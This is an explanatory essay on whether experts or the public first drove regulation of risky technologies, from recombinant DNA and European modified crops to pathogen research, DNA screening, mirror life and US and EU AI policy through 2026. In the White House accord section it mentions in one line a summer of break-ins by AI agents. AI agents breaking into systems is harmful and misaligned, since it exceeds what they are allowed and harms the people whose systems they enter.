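Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its own biologists objected, including Ruth Hubbard and the Nobel laureate George Wald, and a local newspaper reported the dispute in June 1976. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held a hearing on 23 June, the day the NIH released its guidelines. Two weeks later the city council called for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 experiments, which it later extended to seven months.

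The council also set up a review board of eight residents. They included a structural engineer, a nun who worked as a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business, but no molecular biologist. After hearing evidence from both sides for about four months, they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards. The council made these recommendations law in February 1977.

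The residents ended up close to the scientists' position, but their ordinance applied to every laboratory in the city, including those of private companies, which the NIH guidelines did not bind. Despite the ordinance, Cambridge later became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology.

The pressure came from the public, but dissenting experts started it. Without Hubbard, Wald and their allies, the residents would have had little reason to ask what Harvard was building.

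### Did the guidelines head off a federal law?

Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but Congress passed none of them. Kennedy wanted a national commission to regulate it. Federal officials also wanted a law, and a committee of government agencies under Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director who later wrote the history of Asilomar, recommended extending the guidelines to private laboratories.

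Self-regulation partly explains why Congress did not pass the bills. The guidelines let opponents argue that somebody was already dealing with the problem, and they gave scientists time to gather evidence that the experiments were less dangerous than many had feared. But scientists also lobbied hard against the bills, and no accident occurred to strengthen the case for them. If a laboratory worker had died of an engineered infection in 1977, Congress would probably have legislated despite the guidelines.

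Britain offers a rough comparison. Its scientists also observed the 1974 halt, and its government appointed an advisory group that included both scientists and trade unionists. In 1978 ministers still used an existing workplace safety law to require laboratories to notify officials of their experiments. Self-regulation can therefore coexist with legal duties, and the American guidelines probably helped to prevent a law only because the evidence about the risk was reassuring.

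The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. The guidelines still apply to the rest, though the agency published a draft replacement in August 2026. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the new policy would cover all biological hazards while reducing administrative requirements for low-risk research. Officials held six regional listening sessions before drafting it, whereas nobody held any before Asilomar.

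### Modified crops in Europe

In the 1980s, activists such as the German Greens and the British environmental group Green Alliance were questioning genetically modified organisms, but most Europeans had never heard of the technology. In 1990, six years before the first modified soybeans arrived, the European Community (later part of the European Union) adopted a law requiring approval for each release of a modified organism. Insiders therefore wrote the original law, and the public later changed how governments used it.

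Several events then made people anxious about food. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. Genetically modified soybeans arrived from America that autumn. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a researcher in Scotland, said on television that modified potatoes had harmed his rats, though the Royal Society later judged his work flawed.

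Mad cow disease gave people a reason to distrust officials who vouched for food, and campaigners were ready to take advantage of it, although neither the disease nor the cloning of Dolly the sheep was evidence about genetically modified crops. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to modified food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

Retailers yielded to public pressure before the European Union did. The British supermarket chain Iceland announced in March 1998 that it would remove genetically modified ingredients from its own products, and its larger rivals had followed by the spring of 1999.

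### How five governments stopped the approvals

The best evidence that public feeling mattered is a change in how the European Commission, the European Union's executive, used its existing power to approve disputed products alone. The 15 member states had 87 votes, and a disputed product needed 62 to pass. If ministers neither reached 62 nor rejected the product unanimously, the Commission could approve it. It did so in the winter of 1996–97 for a genetically modified maize that only France had supported.

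Austria responded by banning the maize within weeks. In April 1997 more than 1.2 million Austrians, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against genetic engineering, and the European Parliament condemned the Commission's approval by 407 votes to 2.

In June 1999 France, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the Union had rules for labelling and tracing modified products. Together they held 30 votes, which left the other ten countries with 57, short of the 62 needed for approval. The Commission could still have approved crops by itself, as it had two years earlier, but it approved no new ones until 2004.

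The law was the same in 1999 as in 1997, but using it had become politically damaging. Public feeling was only part of the explanation. The Commission was also unusually weak, because all its members had resigned in March 1999 over a fraud scandal. Some governments may have welcomed an excuse to keep out American grain, but they were not protecting their own seed companies, since German, French and British firms were among those that wanted to sell the crops. Harrison's estimate that protest made the freeze much more likely is believable on this evidence, though nobody can check it.

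The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. By the time its panel ruled in 2006, the European Union had adopted strict labelling rules and resumed approvals. The panel found that the EU had caused undue delay and that several national bans lacked a proper risk assessment. It did not decide whether genetically modified food was safe.

Winning the case did little for American seed companies. In 2015 the European Union let each member country ban cultivation without proving a risk. In 2018 EU farmers planted only about 100,000 hectares of modified crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. In December 2025 European negotiators agreed to loosen the rules for newer techniques by exempting many gene-edited plants from most of them.

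### The same crops in the United States

American farmers began planting the same soybeans in 1996, and by 1999 about half of the country's soybeans were genetically modified. Shoppers ate them with little complaint, partly because foods containing them weren't labeled as modified.

The United States had both activists and alarming events. Jeremy Rifkin, who had campaigned against genetic engineering since the 1970s, went to court in the 1980s and helped delay the first authorised outdoor test of a genetically modified bacterium until 1987. In 2000, genetically modified maize that regulators had approved only for animals was found in taco shells. Manufacturers recalled hundreds of products, but the government imposed no freeze.

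American officials had not recently lost the public's trust over the safety of beef. Federal regulators had decided by 1992 that most modified foods needed no special approval, so opponents had no regular vote to block. No state could delay modified foods nationwide, as a few governments could across Europe. By late 1998 Green parties were in government in France and Germany, while the American Greens had no seats in Congress.

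The cases differ in so many ways that the comparison supports only a limited claim. European governments approved crops until 1998 and would probably have continued if voters had stayed calm. But public alarm stopped the approvals only because the procedure gave a few worried governments a veto.

Two Swiss votes show that public support also depends on the exact proposal. In June 1998 two-thirds of voters rejected a broad initiative against genetic engineering, after scientists and drug companies warned that it would damage medical research. In 2005 a majority approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops, and parliament has since extended the ban several times.

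### Pathogen research before COVID-19

In *gain-of-function research*, scientists make an infectious agent better able to spread or cause disease, hoping to predict how it might evolve or to design vaccines. In 2011 news emerged that teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin had altered bird flu so that it could spread between mammals.

Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns for tighter rules, recalls in *Headwinds and harm* that journalists were the first to report this work, that the public picked it up, and that only a tiny number of scientists joined in. He is partly right. A magazine reported the Dutch result in September 2011. But a panel of scientists that advises the American government was already reviewing the unpublished papers when the story reached front pages in December, and the panel asked two journals to leave out important details.

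In January 2012 the researchers announced a voluntary pause, which lasted a year. In March the government issued its first policy for overseeing such work, and the panel withdrew its objection to publishing revised versions of the papers. Press attention probably explains why these steps came so quickly, but experts decided what the policy contained.

The next step came in response to accidents in the summer of 2014, when dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax and scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storeroom on the NIH campus. In July a group of scientists called publicly for limits on creating dangerous new pathogens. In October the Obama administration paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS, citing the recent accidents as a reason. None of the accidents had involved gain-of-function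 research, but they showed that even leading laboratories made mistakes.

In December 2017 the first Trump administration ended the pause and introduced case-by-case review. Neither decision featured in an election campaign.

### Pathogen research after COVID-19

The pandemic turned a dispute among scientists into one between political parties. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) points out that fear of a laboratory accident was mainstream before the argument over COVID-19's origins began. In December 2022 Congress restricted some funding for pathogen research in foreign countries of concern, and in 2023 Florida banned the riskiest research.

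Federal experts meanwhile continued their work. The government's scientific advisers recommended wider oversight in early 2023, and in May 2024 the Biden administration issued a policy based largely on their advice. The policy gave institutions a year to prepare and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order to replace it.

*Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), a Congressional Research Service report, describes the confusion that followed the order. The NIH stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research and withdrew its instructions on the 2024 policy, for which institutions had already written plans. Four days after the order, no other agency had told its grant holders what to do.

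In the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), officials complained that researchers had exploited subjective readings of earlier policies to evade oversight. The order gave the administration 120 days to write a replacement, but the administration missed that deadline by more than ten months.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Earlier policies relied on lists, but officials now judge research by its likely outcome, such as a more harmful or more transmissible agent, and by whether that outcome could seriously harm society. An independent body must review proposals that might fall under the ban. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its grants immediately and become ineligible for new ones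 for up to five years.

The ban does not cover laboratories that take no federal money, and its drafters accept that only a new law could stop all such research. It also does not cover most purely computational work. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor AI in this field but have not banned its use in hazardous projects.

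Scientists disagreed about the result. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology arguing that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some supporters of tighter rules feared that the vague wording would cause confusion.

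The policy was only partly in place in November 2026. Agencies had until 18 October to create the review body. The policy gives two deadlines for their guidance, 17 November in one passage and 16 January 2027 in another. Institutions must also appoint their own reviewers by 16 January. Trump's May 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and reviews exist, and it covers research that reviewers might eventually allow. On 17 November, the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described limits on privately funded research as a matter for a working group to explore.

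Experts raised the alarm about this research years before COVID-19 and had already persuaded governments to pause or review it. The politics that followed the pandemic turned review into a ban. When Trump signed the order, he and his health officials linked it to their belief that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. But hardly any voters named biosecurity as a priority in polls, so the pressure came from a party's committed supporters and appointees rather than from the general public. Wain-Hobson himself credits the change to a new team at the NIH. Without the pandemic, experts would probably have won somewhat stricter reviews, as they did in 2024, but a ban would have been unlikely.

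### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies and scientists led the effort to check who buys synthetic DNA. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Private organisations took the first steps to prevent misuse, and by the mid-2000s they had written screening software that companies could use voluntarily.

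Concern about AI later led the White House to take up the subject. President Biden's 2023 order on AI led to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which encouraged suppliers to screen their orders. President Trump's order of May 2025 called for a tougher version, which the administration issued on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

Researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers, screen orders with software that a federal standards agency has verified, and report suspicious requests. The rules take full effect in October 2027. NTI is a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Its *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* welcomes the penalties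 but objects that the policy does not cover private buyers, just as the NIH guidelines did not cover private laboratories fifty years earlier.

王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, summarises biosecurity experts' reactions to the new US rules on synthetic DNA, which the journal Science collected. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that the standards agency would have enough money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins was concerned about the many DNA-making machines already in laboratories, because the rules cover only new ones.

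Unusually, the industry wants a law that requires screening. A supplier that pays for screening can lose business to one that does not, so careful companies benefit if everyone has to screen. In June 2026, American DNA manufacturers signed FAI's open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), alongside Nobel laureates and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Members of both parties have introduced bills that would cover private buyers as well.

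Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes this momentum to bipartisan security concerns, industry support and several biosecurity incidents, but does not list public demand as a cause. Hopkins also warns of gridlock in Congress and of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulators.

### Mirror life

Most of life's molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might struggle to fight it and its natural predators might not recognise it, so it could spread through people, crops and wild animals. Nobody can build one yet, and Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports estimates that this is 10 to 30 years away.

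Scientists first warned against mirror life in 1992. The European Union, the United States and China all funded projects on it afterwards, some as recently as 2019, so a correct warning from an expert is evidently not enough to change policy.

The December 2024 warning about mirror life was better organised. A large group of scientists published an article in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had hoped to create mirror organisms but changed their minds after studying the risks. That made them hard to dismiss as outsiders who disliked the field. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* notes that the group called for both a moratorium and a public dialogue.

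Scientists and funders were the first to respond to the prospect of mirror bacteria. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the authors believe that no one is now trying to create them, and several American funders have confirmed that they will not fund such work. Some of the authors set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which asked the National Academies to hold a workshop on the science and its possible governance.

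International bodies followed in 2026. In March the United Nations' scientific advisers concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026) lists an explanatory article from the World Health Organization, commitments from the British government, and a joint statement by NTI and a Chinese arms-control association that nobody should ever create such organisms.

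The firmest government action so far came in July 2026, when American officials used a six-word footnote in their policy on pathogen research to add the creation of mirror organisms to the work that federal agencies may not fund. The drafters gave no reason, but the footnote closely follows what the scientists wanted, and no mass campaign had asked for it. In Kingdon's terms, politicians had opened a policy window because of COVID-19, and specialists on a different problem had a proposal ready.

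The scientists' task has been easy in one respect, because no company sells mirror bacteria and no patient depends on them. Stricter limits would be harder to agree on, because researchers study mirror-image molecules as possible drugs, and some of the same techniques could eventually help someone build a mirror cell. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, which could prepare the way for stronger government action. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the United States start work on legislation and treaties at the same time, because these take a long time.

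The public dialogue has barely begun. Most meetings so far have been for scientists, ethicists and officials, so nobody knows how voters would weigh a possible drug against a distant danger.

### Who moved first

| Case | Who moved first | What changed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, United States | Biologists, 1973–74 | Rules for NIH-funded institutions, but no federal law | Since 1976, though much looser from 1978; NIH proposed a replacement in 2026 |
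| Recombinant DNA, Cambridge | Dissenting biologists, then residents, 1976 | A halt, then a law for every laboratory in the city | Halt: seven months; the city still regulates the research |
| Modified crops, Europe | Activists in the 1980s, then shoppers and voters from 1996 | A freeze on approvals, then strict labelling | Freeze: 1998 to 2004; labelling rules continue |
| Pathogen research before 2025 | Scientists, with help from journalists | A funding pause, then case-by-case review | Pause: three years; review: 2017 to 2025 |
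| Pathogen research from 2025 | Scientists raised the alarm; party politics produced the ban | A ban on federal funding | Suspension since May 2025; full rules incomplete in November 2026 |
| Synthetic DNA orders | Scientists and companies, from 2002 | Voluntary screening, then a duty on federally funded buyers | Voluntary since the mid-2000s; duty in full force from October 2027 |
| Mirror life | Biologists, December 2024 | Refusals by funders and a ban on American federal funding | Federal ban since July 2026 |

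## AI policy since 2021 and whether the public or the experts moved first

In the European Union, officials and experts moved before the public. The European Commission proposed the first broad law on AI in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few voters were thinking about the subject. It had been preparing since 2018, when it appointed 52 experts from companies, universities and civil society to advise it. A public consultation in 2020 drew about 1,200 responses from a union of nearly 450 million people.

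In the United States, public concern grew while insiders were already drafting rules, so the order of events is harder to interpret.

### General-purpose models and ChatGPT

The European Commission's 2021 proposal regulated particular uses of AI. It banned a few, such as governments' "social scoring" of citizens, and imposed duties on risky uses such as hiring. It contained almost nothing about *general-purpose models*, which people can use for many tasks and which run today's chatbots.

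The dates only partly support the many accounts that credit ChatGPT with bringing general-purpose AI into the EU's AI Act. EU member states agreed their joint position on the Act on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, and included rules for general-purpose AI. Officials had been working on these rules for about a year, and the Future of Life Institute had asked for something similar in 2021.

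ChatGPT probably made the EU's AI rules stricter. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the law promised rules for very powerful AI. They wrote that they agreed with the core message of that spring's open letter calling for a pause, though not with its more alarming claims. In November, the French, German and Italian governments tried to replace Parliament's binding duties on developers with codes of conduct, partly to protect European start-ups. The compromise reached in December kept binding duties and made them strictest for models whose training takes more than 10^25 calculations.

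The European Union would almost certainly still have passed an AI Act without ChatGPT, though probably with weaker rules for general-purpose models. It is unclear how much of any difference was due to voters, because members of the European Parliament could try ChatGPT themselves, and its release alarmed them directly as well as their constituents.

### A presidential order and a summit

President Biden's administration obtained voluntary safety promises from seven AI companies in July 2023. On 30 October Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to tell the government about training runs that used more than 10^26 calculations and to share the results of their safety tests. He relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, so he did not need Congress to pass a new law.

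Public concern had risen before President Biden issued his executive order on AI. The share of Americans who told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI grew from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. But voters were not demanding an order, and Biden's staff said he had become alarmed himself. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told reporters that Biden had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is a rogue AI. Federal agencies had also published principles for AI and a guide to managing its risks before most people had heard of ChatGPT.

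President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as the Republican platform had promised. This did not follow public demand either, since polls showed that most Americans wanted more regulation of AI.

In March 2023 the British government decided against new AI legislation. In June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an AI summit, two weeks after meeting the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Several companies agreed to let governments test new models, and Britain set up an institute to do so. Experts and executives had persuaded a prime minister within months, but the results depended on the companies' cooperation.

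### Britain's missing bill

In 2024 Britain seemed likely to make those promises binding, but no bill had followed by the autumn of 2026. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Labour won a large majority, and the King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans, mentioned legislation.

Public opposition cannot explain the delay. In a survey that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in 2025, 72% of British people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. The government also had its own specialists testing models and faced no hostile second chamber or president able to veto a law.

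British ministers had reasons to wait, including wanting to attract investment and stay close to the Trump administration. They also had little reason to fear losing seats over the issue. Britain is a counterexample to both routes, because neither favourable public opinion nor experts' access to government produced a law.

### California's two bills

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. It would also have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Both houses passed it by wide margins. Polls that its supporters commissioned found that most Californians favoured it, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it.

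Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, arguing that it regulated AI models by their size and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. He had signed 17 other AI bills in the preceding month. Some dealt with fake election material and digital copies of performers, where the harms were already visible and the people affected were organised.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In a June 2025 report, they recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, based on their recommendations, and Anthropic endorsed it. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it leaves out SB 1047's liability for catastrophes.

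Experts and companies largely determined the content of SB 53. The public fight over SB 1047 also mattered, because Newsom would have had less reason to commission the report if he had not had to explain his veto of that bill.

### Ninety-nine votes to one

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Overriding state law with federal law is called *preemption*. The bill passed by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known about the AI provision and would have voted no if she had.

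Once people noticed the provision, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to it. The advocacy group Public Citizen, quoted in Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025), said the opponents included social conservatives, parents' rights groups, medical professionals and politicians of both parties. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version and then abandoned it, saying that states needed to be able to protect their citizens. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

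The margin makes the opposition look larger than it was. Republicans held 53 seats, so four of them voting with all 47 Democrats would have been enough to remove the provision. Once it was certain to lose, even Senator Ted Cruz, its leading supporter, voted to remove it.

This episode fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics. The technology industry's position did well while few people were paying attention, and collapsed when the subject became controversial. But those who made it controversial were mostly organised groups and state officials defending their own powers. They did not need to wait for AI to become a leading issue in polls, because they could expect voters to agree with them, particularly about protecting children.

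In November 2025 Trump and House Republican leaders tried to put a similar ban into the annual defence bill. That attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

### More state laws

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which regulates the most powerful models, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027. The Illinois legislature then passed SB 315, shortly before the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared state laws with a new federal draft in June 2026.

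These three laws are a small part of what states have attempted. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an industry group's count of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131, or about 12%, became law. The same group asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it.

The industry and the White House have had successes too. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, a safety bill by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader calling it "an unfixable bill", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill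 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. Opposing the White House on AI did not prevent him from winning, though voters may have chosen him for other reasons.

Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia says states act because Congress has not. State legislators also copy one another. Once a bill has survived lobbying in California, legislators in New York or Illinois can use its text, so they need less public pressure to pass their own.

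### The White House accord

By the autumn of 2026 the federal government had moved towards oversight, but only with the companies' consent. In June Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of the most advanced models. In September he and the heads of six companies signed the voluntary accord on safety audits. The accord left open the possibility of future regulation, according to the Associated Press.

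The accord followed the summer's break-ins by AI agents and Amodei's essay on slowing development, and came about five weeks before the midterm elections, so Trump had both an expert warning and an electoral reason to act. The accord's use of voluntary promises from leading companies is easier to explain than its timing. Presidents of either party can announce such promises quickly and without votes in Congress, and Biden had also started with them, when AI mattered less to voters.

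### What AI money achieved in the midterms

Two networks of *super PACs* fought over AI policy in the 2026 elections. Super PACs are political funds that can spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats.

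Their largest contest was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future, which opposed regulation, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act and was one of the best-known supporters of AI regulation. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) used official spending records to show that this race accounted for $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on primaries. As of late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI was. The networks may also have spent little on contested races because giving money to candidates who are certain to win is a reliable way to gain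 access to them later.

The biggest exception was South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", in a state Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier. But Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that the money arrived in the final weeks, as Graham's seat looked increasingly at risk. The super PACs spent the money because she was already vulnerable, so her defeat does not show that their support hurt her.

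### Data centres on the ballot

Voters responded more directly through local ballot measures on data centres. Stan reports that opponents won 40 of 41, while Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says voters passed more than 40. The Cato Institute reports that 21 of the measures, about half, were in Ohio. Some measures banned data centres or paused their construction, while others only required approval for new ones or changed zoning rules.

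These votes are the clearest success of the public route in AI policy so far. Residents raised the issue and voters then approved the rules directly, which is better evidence of their wishes than the election of a candidate who also had views on other issues. Opponents are more likely to get a measure onto the ballot where many people already agree with them, so the towns that voted are not a random sample of American towns. The rules also regulate buildings rather than AI models.

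### Was there an AI mandate?

The elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says that voters appear to have given legislators a mandate to address AI. It cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Greg Casar, who leads the progressive Democrats in the House, called the results an early tremor of a bigger "AI earthquake".

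Several Democrats campaigned on data centres and won, including Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas. Some Republicans also thought the issue had hurt their party. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that the party's message about beating China in AI had not resonated where it needed to. Her account deserves more weight than Casar's because she had less to gain from saying that voters had rejected her party's position.

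But Democrats won almost everywhere, whether or not data centres were prominent in the race. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. If voters had mainly been punishing the industry's allies, Republicans backed by Public First should have done noticeably better than those backed by Leading the Future. The general swing against Republicans explains both sets of defeats more simply.

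The exit polls cannot settle the question either. The Cato Institute notes that voters who called AI a major factor were more likely to choose the Democrat. Suppose an electorate contains 100 firm Democrats and 100 firm Republicans, and 60 of the Democrats and 40 of the Republicans call AI a major factor. Those 100 voters will split 60 to 40 for the Democrat even if AI changed no votes.

A fairer test than counting wins and losses would compare Democrats who campaigned on AI with Democrats in similar districts who ignored it, and measure how much each improved on the party's previous result. The available evidence supports only the weaker claim that criticising data centres was politically safe and probably helped in some places. It does not show that voters asked Congress for any particular rule on advanced models.

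Believing they have a mandate can still change what politicians do. House members of both parties launched an AI safety caucus in November, and incoming Democratic committee leaders promised investigations. Some of those leaders were also lobbying against a special committee on AI to protect their own committees' authority over the subject. Voters had helped choose the majority but had no part in that dispute.

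### How the FRONTIER Act changed

An election can affect policy even when voters have never heard of the clause it affects. One example is the 269-page draft of a broad AI law that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. It would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

The draft drew a hostile response. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had already begun advertising in Massachusetts to urge Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The country's largest union federation and 203 state legislators from 42 states objected to the draft. The leaders of a Democratic commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial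 Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) sets out the bill's main duties. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations would have to publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a public safety plan and a yearly audit. The very largest developers would have to let a licensed outside organisation assess their safety continuously.

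The government could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines partly by whether one incident could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The government could renew a final order only after a new finding of danger.

The July bill overrode fewer state laws than the June draft. It barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office named the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of the clause's targets. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI.

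On 19 November, 16 days after the election, Trahan released a summary of a revised version with *floor preemption*, under which a federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws remain in force. For example, if the federal rule gave developers 15 days to report an incident, it would override a state's 30-day deadline but not a three-day one. The July clause would have barred states from imposing either deadline as a new duty. Trahan had not published the full text of the revision by late November.

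The process had started before the election, though the timing might suggest that the election caused it. The first narrowing, in July, followed seven weeks of comments. According to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft and supported the bill after the sponsors changed it. Public Citizen had called for a floor even earlier, in November 2025. A new version was also due. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December.

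The election changed whose votes Trahan needed. While Republicans controlled the House, she could hardly advance a bill without a Republican partner. The July announcement, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), presented a uniform national standard as one of the bill's main purposes, and in it Trahan also praised "a single, clear national standard". Democrats would hold the majority from January 2027, and their own commission had rejected the June draft. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

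Most likely, advocacy groups and state legislators supplied the idea of a floor and the election made it worth adopting. If Republicans had kept the House, a bill with a floor would probably have had no Republican sponsor and no hearing. If so, the public was essential to the change, but mostly through a general swing to the Democrats. Trahan's messages from those weeks, which are not public, might show whether she was also responding to voters' worries about AI.

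### What was federal law in December 2026

In early December 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. Congress had passed a few narrow measures, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Congress had not required developers to test their models, report incidents or accept audits.

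Congress had not overridden the states' AI laws either. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the main attempts over the previous year had come from the executive branch. The table shows the status of each federal attempt.

| Date | Attempt | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Ten-year bar in the budget bill | The Senate removed it in July 2025 |
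| November 2025 | Ban in the defence bill | Failed |
| December 2025 | Executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and withholding some broadband money | In force, but cannot repeal a state law |
| March 2026 | White House framework asking Congress for a light national standard | Not law |
| June 2026 | Three-year bar in Obernolte and Trahan's draft | The sponsors narrowed it in July |
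| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws | A proposal |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | In committee, with the preemption clause under revision |

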